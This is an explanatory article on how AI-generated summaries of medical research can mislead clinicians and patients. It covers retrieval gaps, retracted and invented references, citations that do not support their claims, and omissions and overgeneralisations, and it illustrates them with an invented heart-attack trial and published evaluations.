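# AI-generated summaries of medical research in patient care: how they go wrong and why they need checking

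## How medical evidence reaches patients, and where AI summaries come in

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn from large amounts of text and write answers or summaries on request. Clinicians and patients now use them to find out what medical research has shown. The resulting text, called a literature summary, describes what one or more published medical studies found. A doctor may read one between appointments while choosing a drug, and a patient may read one on the evening after a diagnosis. Hospitals also use LLMs for a different task, summarising individual patients' records rather than published research.

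Researchers, journal editors and guideline panels were condensing medical research for busy readers long before LLMs existed, and each summary left something out. To see what an LLM can distort, it helps to know what a medical finding consists of and how much of it usually reaches the patient.

### What a finding consists of

In an invented trial, researchers recruit 10,000 people aged 55 to 75 who have had one heart attack, excluding anyone with kidney disease. Half get a new drug and half get a placebo, a pill that looks the same but has no active ingredient. Everyone keeps taking their usual medicines. The trial is randomised, meaning that chance alone decides who gets the drug, so the researchers can attribute a later difference between the groups to it. After three years, they count second heart attacks and serious bleeds.

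| Over three years | Drug (5,000 people) | Placebo (5,000 people) | Relative risk | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second heart attack | 150 (3.0%) | 200 (4.0%) | 0.75 | 1 percentage point fewer |
| Serious bleeding | 100 (2.0%) | 50 (1.0%) | 2.0 | 1 percentage point more |

The relative risk of a heart attack is 3.0 ÷ 4.0 = 0.75, so the drug cut the risk by 25%. The absolute risk fell from 4.0% to 3.0%, or one percentage point. Doctors often convert this absolute reduction into a number needed to treat, which here is 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100. This means 100 people must take the drug for three years for one of them to avoid a heart attack. All of these figures are correct, but "25%" sounds much more impressive than "one in a hundred".

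The same calculation for bleeding gives one extra serious bleed for every 100 people treated, so on average the drug causes one serious bleed for each heart attack it prevents. A write-up could report "25% fewer heart attacks, with serious bleeding in only 2% of patients" without including a false number. But it would give the benefit in relative terms and the harm in absolute terms, and few readers would notice that the two are about the same size.

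Absolute figures also depend on the patient. If a patient's risk of a heart attack starts at 1%, the same 25% reduction lowers it to 0.75%, so 400 such patients would need treatment to prevent one heart attack. If the drug causes as much extra bleeding in them as it did in the trial, treating those 400 would also cause four extra serious bleeds.

Chance affects the result too, because another 10,000 people would have produced slightly different counts. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. If they ran the trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. Here the standard error of the logarithm of the relative risk is √(1/150 − 1/5,000 + 1/200 − 1/5,000), or about 0.106, which gives a 95% interval for the relative risk of 0.61 to 0.92. The true reduction in risk could plausibly be anywhere from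 8% to 39%. If the interval had included 1.0, the data would have been compatible with the drug having no effect.

The last item is the certainty of evidence, a formal rating of how far a body of evidence can be trusted, from very low to high. In GRADE, the most widely used scheme, reviewers start randomised trials at "high" and mark them down for problems such as flawed conduct, inconsistent results, or participants who differ from the patients in question. If one in eight people had dropped out of the invented trial and nobody knew what happened to them, reviewers might well rate its evidence "moderate".

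A summary that keeps all of this is still short:

> In people aged 55 to 75 with one previous heart attack and no kidney disease, adding the drug to usual care for three years lowered the risk of a second heart attack from 4.0% to 3.0% compared with placebo (relative risk 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.92) and raised the risk of serious bleeding from 1.0% to 2.0% (moderate certainty).

A good summary of a trial states the population, treatment, comparison, outcome, size of effect, confidence interval, harms and certainty of the evidence. Omitting any of these can mislead. If the summary doesn't mention that the trial excluded people with kidney disease, a doctor may give the drug to a patient who has it. A reader who isn't told that the drug was compared with placebo may assume it beat an existing treatment, which the trial didn't test.

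### From the trial to the bedside

The researchers publish an article of perhaps a dozen pages, with appendices, that opens with an abstract of about 300 words. Many readers see only the abstract, since it is free and the article often is not. The abstract of the invented trial has room for the 25% and probably for the confidence interval, but the kidney exclusion, the dropouts and the definition of a "serious" bleed may well appear only in the article. The researchers also choose what the abstract emphasizes, and they have an interest in the drug looking good.

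One or more years later, another team includes the trial in a systematic review, a study that finds, appraises and combines all the research on one question by a stated method. This helps a lot because a single trial's result can be a fluke, and the review compares it with the others. But the trial is now only one line in a chart, and the combined figure averages over different doses, ages and lengths of treatment. The review also leaves out any trial published after the team's last search.

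A guideline panel then reads the review and writes something like "consider the drug for adults who have had a heart attack". To do this, the panel has to judge how many bleeds are acceptable for each heart attack prevented, which a trial cannot settle. The panel's numbers and reasons usually sit in a supporting document that few clinicians open. In a ten-minute appointment, the doctor may reduce all this to "it cuts heart attacks by a quarter", and the patient may hear "this will protect your heart". That patient may be 81 with weak kidneys, unlike anyone in the trial.

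Reference works shorten this route. In UpToDate, which many hospitals use, expert clinicians summarise the literature for colleagues to consult while treating patients. Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* that new evidence often appears faster than such experts can add it. A broad review may also lack the detail that a particular case needs. LLMs fill that gap well because they can answer a narrow question in seconds. But they can also take a reader straight from an abstract to a treatment decision, bypassing the reviews and guidelines in which experts assess whether a trial is credible.

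### How an LLM writes a summary

An LLM writes one word or word fragment at a time. It calculates how probable each possible next piece is, given the request and the text so far, picks one, and repeats. The probabilities come from training, which adjusted billions of internal numbers until the program predicted existing text well. Without other help, an LLM that receives a question about the heart-attack trial has only those numbers to work from. It has no copy of the article, and if the trial came out after the training data were collected, those data contain nothing about it. The LLM can produce a fluent paragraph whether or not its training data covered the trial. Most medical tools therefore add retrieval, which means that the tool searches for papers and gives their text to the LLM before it writes. The system that Lozano and colleagues built for headache medicine is a typical example.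 An LLM first turns the question into a search query for PubMed, the main public index of medical papers. The system fetches matching abstracts, and an LLM selects the relevant ones, condenses each, and merges them into one answer with references.

Earlier studies that Lozano and colleagues reviewed consistently found fewer invented statements with retrieval than without it. Retrieval also gives the reader sources to check. But it does not change what those sources contain, and this system fetched only abstracts. If the abstract of the heart-attack trial left out the kidney exclusion, a system like this one would miss it.

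### Four kinds of tool

Tools that summarize literature differ mostly in who picks the papers. With a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, the user can pick them, as when a doctor uploads one article and asks for the main findings. The summary then covers only that article, and the doctor has the original to compare it with.

A regular digest sends subscribers summaries without their having asked a question. Each week or month, an editor or a program gathers new trials in a field, and an LLM writes a few lines on each. Subscribers use the digest to keep up, but they tend to read about each trial on its own, without the older trials that may contradict it.

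Question-answering services for clinicians use software to choose papers when someone asks a question. The best known is OpenEvidence, an American company that Daniel Nadler founded in 2022. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early evaluations, describes it as retrieving information from curated sources and citing them explicitly. Stenlund (2026) reports in *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* that these sources include the New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA, and that the company earns most of its money from advertising to health professionals. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* noted that pharmaceutical companies are among the advertisers. In July 2026 the company added a feature that applies the GRADE framework to the literature behind its answers, according to Pennic (2026) in *OpenEvidence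 Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*.

These services are moving into hospitals' software. In early December 2026, OpenEvidence offered every US hospital free integration with its electronic record system, as Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*. Its rival Doximity, a professional network for doctors, had sold its AI tools to more than 190 health systems by November and formed a partnership with UpToDate, according to Landi (2026) in *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems*. Stanford Medicine (2026) observed that doctors often use such tools without going through the hospital IT departments that would normally approve them. OpenEvidence has, however, withdrawn from the EU and the UK.

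The last kind is the AI answer that a public search engine such as Google places above its list of links. It appears whether or not the person wanted one. It can draw on hospital web pages, news stories and forums as well as studies, and most of its readers have no medical training.

### Who uses them, and for what

The best evidence on clinicians comes from a study led by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital and published in JAMA on October 15, 2026. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues analysed OpenEvidence logs from January 2024 to June 2026. In that time, 952,008 verified US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent about 271 million questions. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. Questions per user rose from 18 a month to almost 40, according to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026). Nurse practitioners and physician assistants asked more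 questions per month (44.5) than physicians (37.1).

The researchers used an LLM to sort 38.8 million of the questions, or about one in seven, by purpose, according to Gesund.at. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9% concerned clinical decisions. Among physicians, 33.1% of questions were about treatment and management, 14.1% about drug information, and 13.9% about diagnosis. So doctors consult the service mainly about what to do for a patient, where a missing exclusion or a confusion of relative with absolute risk can do damage.

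They also consult it about fields they know less well. The share of questions outside the asker's specialty ranged from 35% in the lowest specialty to 88% in emergency medicine, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Physicians within ten years of graduation used the service most relative to their share of the workforce. It makes sense that specialists ask about other fields, because they have less need to look things up in their own, but this also means that many readers of these answers are poorly placed to spot a wrong one.

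The study counted questions and did not examine whether the answers were right or whether patients did better. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and JAMA's publisher licenses content to the company, as Jeannot (2026) points out in *OpenEvidence*. Neither tie casts much doubt on a count of logged questions, but both would matter more in a study of accuracy. Jeannot adds that most published evaluations test diagnosis and exam questions, so they provide little evidence about how well the tools answer the treatment questions that doctors mostly ask. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* and built their evaluation on 620 real questions from physicians.

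OpenEvidence claims that almost two-thirds of US physicians, roughly 650,000 people, actively use its service. That is more than the 556,200 the Harvard team counted over two and a half years. If the company's figures are right, the US has about a million physicians, and the Harvard count is a little over half of them. The two counts may use different definitions or end dates.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) gives a still lower figure. The AMA surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026, and 39% of those who answered the question said they used AI summaries of medical research and standards of care in their practice, up from 13% in 2024. This was the most common use of AI in the survey. The AMA's headline figure, that over 80% of physicians use AI professionally, is too high because it includes 9% who were unsure which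 AI tools their practice offered. Only 72% reported an actual use. Some of the gap between 39% and two-thirds may come from the months between the survey and the company's claim, and some from doctors who look things up now and then but would not call it part of their practice.

KFF, an American health policy research organisation, found that 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). Most users wanted quick advice, and some, especially younger adults, had trouble affording or reaching a doctor. A later KFF poll (2026) found that 29% used chatbots for health information at least monthly, about as many as used social media. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that growth over the past year was strongest among people aged 45 and older and first-time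 users.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that people use chatbots to work out a diagnosis on their own and to learn more about lab results or treatments, and that nearly all of them find the information helpful. That rating is the users' own, and a patient who has not read the research behind an answer has little way of telling whether it is right. These polls also cover chatbots in particular, so they may miss people who only read the AI answer at the top of a search page.

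## Finding the papers: missing studies and citations that do not support the claim

Suppose a doctor asks a question-answering service whether the heart-attack drug from the invented trial is safe for a 70-year-old with weak kidneys. The service turns the question into a search query, ranks the matching papers and passes text from the top few to the LLM. The doctor sees only the answer and its citations, and cannot tell from the screen whether the search missed the best trial or the LLM received only an abstract.

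### From the question to the search results

Many medical search systems compare meanings rather than exact words. They convert the query and every stored passage into lists of numbers, and rank the passages by how close their numbers are to the query's. This works well for finding text on the same topic, but the passage that answers a question may not resemble the question. A paper on how the kidneys clear the drug could answer the doctor's question without mentioning heart attacks.

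*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 18 medical experts checked each step of a typical system of this kind. Half of the 200 test questions came from patients and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and each had a list of facts that an adequate answer must contain. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages retrieved contained any of the listed facts, and for 31% of the questions none did. Retrieving more passages helped only gradually and brought in more irrelevant text. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, included some of this material in its answer.

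An LLM can rewrite the query to improve the search, but the new query depends on the LLM's first guess. In one case, a child had an infection called ehrlichiosis, but the LLM's first guess was parvovirus, so the search returned papers on parvovirus and none on ehrlichiosis.

Poor retrieval can be worse than none. The experts rated 68% of GPT-4o's answers factual without retrieval and 62% with it. Standard retrieval also lowered the accuracy of the much newer GPT-5.4 by 5 percentage points on diagnostic cases published in JAMA, though better queries and a filter for irrelevant passages recovered most of the loss. These results seem to conflict with the earlier studies in which retrieval reduced invented statements. Kim and colleagues suggest that the training data of strong models already covers most of the established medicine that such questions test, so retrieved passages add little and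 sometimes mislead. That reasoning doesn't apply to a trial too new to be in the training data.

### Missed trials

A search that finds relevant papers may still miss others. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, compared chatbots with Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews. In July 2026, they put the questions from 20 new Cochrane reviews to three chatbots with web search and asked for individual studies. They described the user in each prompt as a patient, a clinician or a researcher, and ran every version four times, which gave 720 answers.

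The average answer cited 39.2% of the studies that the Cochrane reviewers had included. ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) cited 63.1%, Claude Sonnet 5 37.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 17.3%. Much of this gap comes from how many studies each model cites, since ChatGPT listed about 16 per answer and Gemini about 4. The user's stated role also made a slight difference. In otherwise identical prompts, users described as researchers got 42.8% of the included studies and those described as patients got 36.1%. Repeating a prompt also changed the list. Two Gemini answers to the same prompt shared, on average, only 56% of the included studies that either of them cited.

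The chatbots were more likely to cite large trials. Each doubling of a trial's size raised the odds that at least one answer cited it by 50%, after allowing for the trial's age, citation rate and whether it was free to read. This may do less harm than it seems to, because large trials give more precise results and usually dominate the combined figure in a systematic review. But the only trial in people with weak kidneys may well be small, and so more likely to be missed.

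The 39.2% probably understates how well chatbots do in ordinary use, because Liu and colleagues told them to avoid systematic reviews so that they could not copy the Cochrane list. A doctor would not add that instruction, and a chatbot that found the Cochrane review would have a better source than any single trial. A short answer doesn't need to cite every trial, but a reader should not assume its citations are a complete list of the evidence.

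### Which sources, and how much of them

A tool that searches the open web also finds news sites and blogs. In March 2025, Masanneck and colleagues put 130 questions based on American Academy of Neurology guidelines to Perplexity, an AI search service (*Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, 2025). Its basic model answered 60% correctly when it could search the whole web and 78% when it could search only the academy's sites. Two stronger models improved from about 80% to just under 90%. Doctors would probably see smaller gains in practice, because the restriction limited the tool to the sites that held the answers. Still, when the basic model searched the whole web, its answers had half the odds of a higher rating if they cited even one non-professional source.

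Paywalls limit what the LLM receives. If a tool can't open a subscription article, it may pass on only the free abstract, as Lozano and colleagues designed their headache system to do. The citation looks the same either way, so the doctor can't tell whether the LLM received the full article or only the abstract. Paywalls may also affect which papers a tool uses. In *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, scientists who examined an LLM-written review found that it drew mostly on free articles and almost entirely neglected subscription journals. But Liu and colleagues tested newer chatbots on many more topics and found no significant link between whether a trial was free to read and whether a chatbot cited it.

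A paper can also be out of date, even if it is complete and free to read. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues in general terms that an LLM will readily use an old result from a search without recognising that later work has superseded it. Readers may not notice, because the old paper is real and does contain the result.

### Retracted papers

Journals retract, or formally withdraw, a paper when they learn of errors or misconduct that make it unreliable. The paper often stays online with a notice attached, but copies without the notice still circulate.

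LLMs that cannot search the web usually fail to identify retracted papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three such models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known papers that had been retracted before October 2023, months before the models' training data ended. The models wrongly described 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. In an earlier paper, *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall et al. (2025) had ChatGPT 4o-mini assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. This test is closer to ordinary use because the prompt asked only about quality, and few people who ask for a summary also ask whether the paper has been retracted.

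A tool with web access can look up a paper's retraction notice, but in mid-2025 many did not. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers, most of them medical. The papers included Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, which started the scare over the MMR vaccine and autism, and a 2020 study of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19. For each paper, the researchers asked for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary, and then asked whether and why the journal had retracted it. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, handled all five requests correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools built for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did so for none. In overviews and lists, the tools presented between 2 and 8 of the 15 papers without warning that they had been retracted.

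Labenbacher and colleagues think the research tools may have done worse because they rely on their own databases, which their makers don't regularly update from PubMed. The team examined OpenEvidence separately because it covers only health care. It did well on topic overviews but poorly at identifying retracted papers.

Chatbots also mistake sound papers for retracted ones. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of references, many by Joachim Boldt, the researcher with the most retractions. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of his retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18% of his sound ones. They flagged only about 4.5% of sound papers by other authors named J. Boldt, so Joachim Boldt's reputation may have affected the results.

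All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer tools may do better. Some of the tested models did give warnings. *AI misuse of retracted literature* reports that ChatGPT-4o used retracted stem-cell papers in 74 of 93 answers and pointed out the retraction in 47 of those.

### Invented references

An LLM working without retrieval writes a reference as it writes any other text, by adding one likely piece after another. The reference can have plausible authors, a real journal and a sensible title even if the paper doesn't exist. Identifiers are especially hard to get right. A DOI, the permanent code that publishers give an article, is largely arbitrary, so the paper's content doesn't help an LLM predict it.

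Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature*, measured such errors in the free versions of five chatbots. They randomly selected 40 research articles published between January 2024 and July 2025, ten each from the BMJ, JAMA, The Lancet and The New England Journal of Medicine. They gave every chatbot each article's abstract and asked for ten key references with the title, year, DOI, PubMed number and Google Scholar link. They then asked it to confirm those details. In total, they requested 2,000 references.

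The researchers checked every reference by hand and gave it one point each for a correct DOI, PubMed number and Google Scholar link. They added one point for relevance if the original article also cited it, or two if it was the original article itself. They then divided the total by the number of checks that applied. A reference with a correct DOI and link but a wrong PubMed number would score 2 out of 4, or 0.5, if the original article did not cite it.

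| Chatbot (400 references each) | Correct DOI | Correct PubMed number | Correct Google Scholar link | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 253 | 146 | 346 | 149 |
| ChatGPT | 193 | 131 | 220 | 118 |
| DeepSeek | 70 | 33 | 177 | 49 |
| Perplexity | 55 | 35 | 47 | 61 |
| Gemini | 53 | 27 | 56 | 45 |

The average score was 0.29, ranging from 0.57 for Grok to 0.11 for Gemini. Of all the references, 47.8% failed every check that applied, from 11.2% for Grok to 78.5% for Gemini. These failures may include real papers, because a real and useful paper also scores zero if its identifiers are wrong and the original article did not cite it. The chatbots were free versions from 2025, such as Grok-2 and GPT-4.1.

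The July 2026 test by Liu and colleagues better reflects current chatbots with web search. Among the 7,676 citations that they could trace to a real study, 3.0% had an error such as a wrong year. Only 23 further citations matched no real publication, all of them from Claude. The results differ from those of Gao and colleagues partly because Liu and colleagues accepted a citation with a wrong detail if the rest clearly identified one study. But invented references are now rare when a chatbot searches the web. In a 2024 test that Liu and colleagues cite, 29% to 91% of the references from three LLMs counted as hallucinated.

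Even with retrieval, an LLM can add references from memory to the ones it was given. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 11% of GPT-4o's references and 35% of Llama's matched no retrieved passage. Of the unmatched references they checked, the researchers could not confirm that 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's existed. If those samples are typical, about 1.5% of GPT-4o's references overall and more than a quarter of Llama's were unverifiable.

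Some tests of recent models still find high rates of unverifiable or faulty references. *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* reports that 15 of 45 references could not be verified as PubMed articles, though all 45 came from one output on one topic. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, 33% of 88 GPT-5 answers to orthopaedic exam questions included invented or misrepresented references. The rate was 50% for wrong answers and 16% for right ones. Half of the sampled answers were wrong, but GPT-5 got 78% of the whole exam right, so the rate across the exam would be nearer 23%.

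Invented references have also reached medical journals. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million papers. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. An invented reference in a summary may therefore also appear in a real article's reference list.

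### Real references that do not support the claim

A mismatched citation is harder to spot than an invented one. Kim and colleagues describe an answer in which GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a published study. Participants in that study did take 400 mg of ibuprofen, but the study measured how the body absorbs and clears the drug (its pharmacokinetics), not which dose is safe. To support the claim, researchers would have to give different doses to comparable people and count the harms. A doctor who clicked the link and skimmed the abstract would see the right drug and dose and might well not check further.

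The ibuprofen statement is an unsupported claim because its source neither states nor implies it, though it could still be true. A contradicted claim, by contrast, conflicts with its source. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-4 wrote that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, and cited a paper that had concluded the opposite.

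A working link shows only that a page exists. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. A trial in 50-year-olds with healthy kidneys might fully support the claim that "the drug reduces heart attacks" but still be a poor basis for treating the doctor's 70-year-old patient.

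Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford built SourceCheckup to test whether sources support claims, and described it in a 2024 preprint and in Nature Communications in 2025. The program asks a chatbot medical questions and splits each answer into single statements. GPT-4 then checks whether at least one of the answer's sources supports each statement. For example, "The drug cuts heart attacks by 25% and is safe in kidney disease" would become two statements. If the sources supported only the first, the answer would not count as fully supported. GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of physicians more often than individual physicians agreed with each other.

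In those early tests, retrieval stopped GPT-4 from citing dead links, but up to 30% of its statements were not supported by any source it cited, and nearly half its answers contained at least one such statement. For questions based on a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors for advice, the cited sources fully supported only 30% of answers. The models tested are now several generations old.

Kim and colleagues later found that fewer than half of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o and Llama cited were relevant to the question. Yet 95% of GPT-4o's statements that cited an irrelevant passage were still factual, compared with 97% of those that cited a relevant one. A reader who relies on the citations cannot tell which of the badly cited statements are false.

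A study of newer models found a similar gap between being right and having support. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, gave GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 the text of 97 randomised trials and asked them to judge each trial's risk of bias, meaning flaws in its conduct that could distort the result, and explain their judgements. For each judgement, a search program found the five best-matching passages in the trial report, and GPT-5 decided whether they supported it. When the researchers reduced the answers to two categories, the models agreed with human reviewers 78% to 98% of the time, depending on the type of bias. But GPT-5 found support in the passages for only 60% to 65% of the judgements.

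The other 35% to 40% were probably not all invented. Support rose when the researchers raised the number of passages from one to five, so some of the missing evidence may have been elsewhere in the report. A correct judgement may also rest on something the report leaves out, which leaves no passage to quote. GPT-3.5, a far weaker model, scored almost as well as GPT-5, which suggests that the method itself held the scores down. But the method does detect some real differences, because GPT-5's support fell from 65.5% to 55.9% when the researchers cut its reasoning to a minimum. The models were explaining judgements about trials they had been given, so doctors can't use these results to estimate how many of the citations in a chatbot's answer would support its claims.

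## Condensing one paper: omissions, wrong numbers and conclusions that are too broad

When retrieval finds the right paper, the LLM has to condense several thousand words into perhaps 150. Having the paper in its input makes the LLM far more likely to write the paper's names and figures than other ones, so most of the summary usually matches the paper. But the LLM does not look up each figure before writing it, and patterns from its training still influence what it writes. For example, many texts about drugs contain the phrase "safe and effective", so an LLM may add it to a summary of a trial that was too small to show safety.

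When an LLM shortens a paper, it can leave out details without the reader noticing. For example, "The drug reduced heart attacks" reads as complete even if the LLM dropped the patients' ages, the dose or the comparison with placebo.

### Six kinds of error

The abstract below describes the invented heart-attack trial. This version includes the kidney exclusion and also gives the number of deaths.

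> We randomly assigned 10,000 people aged 55 to 75, with one previous heart attack and no kidney disease, to take the drug or a placebo in addition to usual care for three years. In the drug group, 150 people (3.0%) had a second heart attack, compared with 200 (4.0%) in the placebo group (relative risk 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.92). Serious bleeding occurred in 100 people (2.0%) in the drug group and 50 (1.0%) in the placebo group. The number of deaths did not differ significantly (240 in the drug group and 250 in the placebo group; relative risk 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.14).

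| Error | What the LLM does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out something the reader needs | "The drug reduced second heart attacks," with no mention of bleeding |
| Wrong number | Gives a figure that differs from the source's | "Second heart attacks fell from 4% to 2%" |
| Unsupported claim | Adds something the source neither states nor implies | "The drug works by preventing blood clots" |
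| Contradicted claim | Writes something that conflicts with the source | "Serious bleeding was equally common in both groups" |
| Overgeneralisation | Extends the conclusion to more people, settings or times than the study covered | "The drug prevents heart attacks in adults" |
| Changed certainty | Makes a finding sound more or less certain than the source does | "The trial proved that the drug has no effect on deaths" |

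The error in the last example is easy to miss because the abstract does report no significant difference in deaths. But the confidence interval runs from 19% fewer deaths to 14% more, so the trial did not settle whether the drug affects deaths.

These errors can overlap. If the LLM leaves out "no kidney disease", that omission also makes the conclusion too broad.

### Three errors in one fluent summary

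An LLM might summarise the abstract like this:

> In a randomised trial of 10,000 people, adding the drug to usual care for three years prevented a second heart attack in 25% of patients. Serious bleeding was uncommon, affecting 2% of those who took the drug. The drug is an effective option for people who have had a heart attack.

The summary's claim that the drug prevented a second heart attack in 25% of patients is wrong. The drug cut the risk by 25%, from 4% in the placebo group to 3% in the treated group, which means it prevented one heart attack for every hundred people treated. A doctor who believed the summary would expect it to prevent one for every four, and might accept a risk of bleeding that the real benefit does not justify.

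The bleeding rate is correct, but the LLM omitted the placebo group's rate of 1%. Without it, the doctor can't see that the drug doubled the risk, and may not think to ask whether the patient has had a stomach ulcer or already takes aspirin.

The last sentence overgeneralises because it drops the age limits and the kidney exclusion. It appears to cover the 70-year-old with weak kidneys, who would not have qualified for the trial. If the kidneys normally clear the drug, it could build up in that patient's blood and make bleeding more likely.

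A doctor who checked each sentence against the abstract would probably catch the 25%. The other two errors are harder to catch because the doctor has to notice what is missing.

### Early tests: few inventions, more omissions

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization*, found no standard names for such errors and made up their own. They had GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT summarise the abstracts of 53 Cochrane reviews in four sentences each, without showing the models the reviewers' conclusions. Each abstract was a single document but described several trials. Experts in each field judged the summaries.

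The researchers used "contradiction" to mean a contradicted claim. In one case, the LLM wrote that atypical antipsychotics are effective for psychosis in dementia, though the review had found a negligible effect. A doctor who relied on this might prescribe a drug with real side effects for almost no benefit. The researchers called changed certainty a "certainty illusion", which can also make evidence look weaker. In their example, a review had found moderate-certainty evidence that adding a procedure on narrowed arteries in the brain to medical treatment raised the short-term risk of stroke and death. The LLM described this evidence as low quality, so a reader might have taken the warning less seriously. The researchers' "fabricated errors" are unsupported claims, and their "attribute errors" concern details such as which type of dementia a review covered.

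ChatGPT did best when it received only the objectives and main results. Fewer than 10% of those summaries contained a factual inconsistency, and fewer than 10% could have led to harm. The experts found no fabricated statements in ChatGPT's summaries. They attributed the potential for harm mainly to misinterpretations and missing information. One summary gave the number of trials as four instead of two, but the experts did not think this error could hurt a patient.

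*Quality, Accuracy, and Bias in ChatGPT-Based Summarization of Medical Abstracts* (Hake, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT-3.5 on 140 abstracts from 14 journals. Its summaries were on average 70% shorter than the abstracts. Two physicians rated each summary, and the median accuracy score was 92.5 out of 100. Four summaries (2.9%) had serious inaccuracies, meaning ones that would change a major interpretation of the study, and 20 (14%) had minor ones.

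The four serious cases were quite different. ChatGPT listed every significant risk factor in one study except being female. It implied that two treatment groups in another study had the same main outcome, when their main outcomes were different. It described a trial as double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was getting which treatment, though the abstract stated that it was open-label, meaning that both knew. And it wrote that one study's results were consistent across subgroups, when the abstract gave subgroup results for only one of many outcomes. Of the 20 minor inaccuracies, 18 were lost details. For example, ChatGPT might report a statistically significant effect without making clear that it was perhaps too small to matter to patients.

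The physicians compared the summaries with the abstracts, so these counts exclude anything that the abstracts themselves left out or exaggerated.

LLMs also omitted information more often than they invented it when they worked from full trial reports. In *Can ChatGPT assist authors with abstract writing in medical journals?* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote abstracts for published trials. GPT-3.5 invented information only 0.03 times per abstract on average. But the original abstracts scored better than GPT-3.5's on 10 of 18 items in a standard reporting checklist, and better than GPT-4's on 14. The originals came from leading journals with rigorous peer review, so they were a demanding comparison.

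### Conclusions that are too broad

A summary can avoid all the errors that Hake and colleagues called serious and still have too broad a conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often this happens. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, of which 4,300 condensed abstracts and 600 condensed full articles. They classified a conclusion as generalised if it had at least one of three features:

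- It described a whole category without a number or a word such as "many", as in "the drug prevents heart attacks". Linguists call this a generic.
- It put a result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people in the study.
- It recommended an action.

One of their examples concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The abstract reported that two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. The model LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving their blood sugar. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with placebo, and it added a claim of safety that was not in the conclusion it was condensing.

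Of the 100 original abstracts from medical journals, 20% had a generalised conclusion. The table shows the percentage for summaries of those abstracts by five of the models, with and without an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
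| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

The study's best-known result is that LLaMA 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. These figures are percentage-point increases over the original texts' rate of 20%. DeepSeek's rate was 46% with a simple request (46 − 20 = 26), and LLaMA 3.3's was 93% with a request for accuracy (93 − 20 = 73). The Claude models' rates did not differ significantly from that of the original texts.

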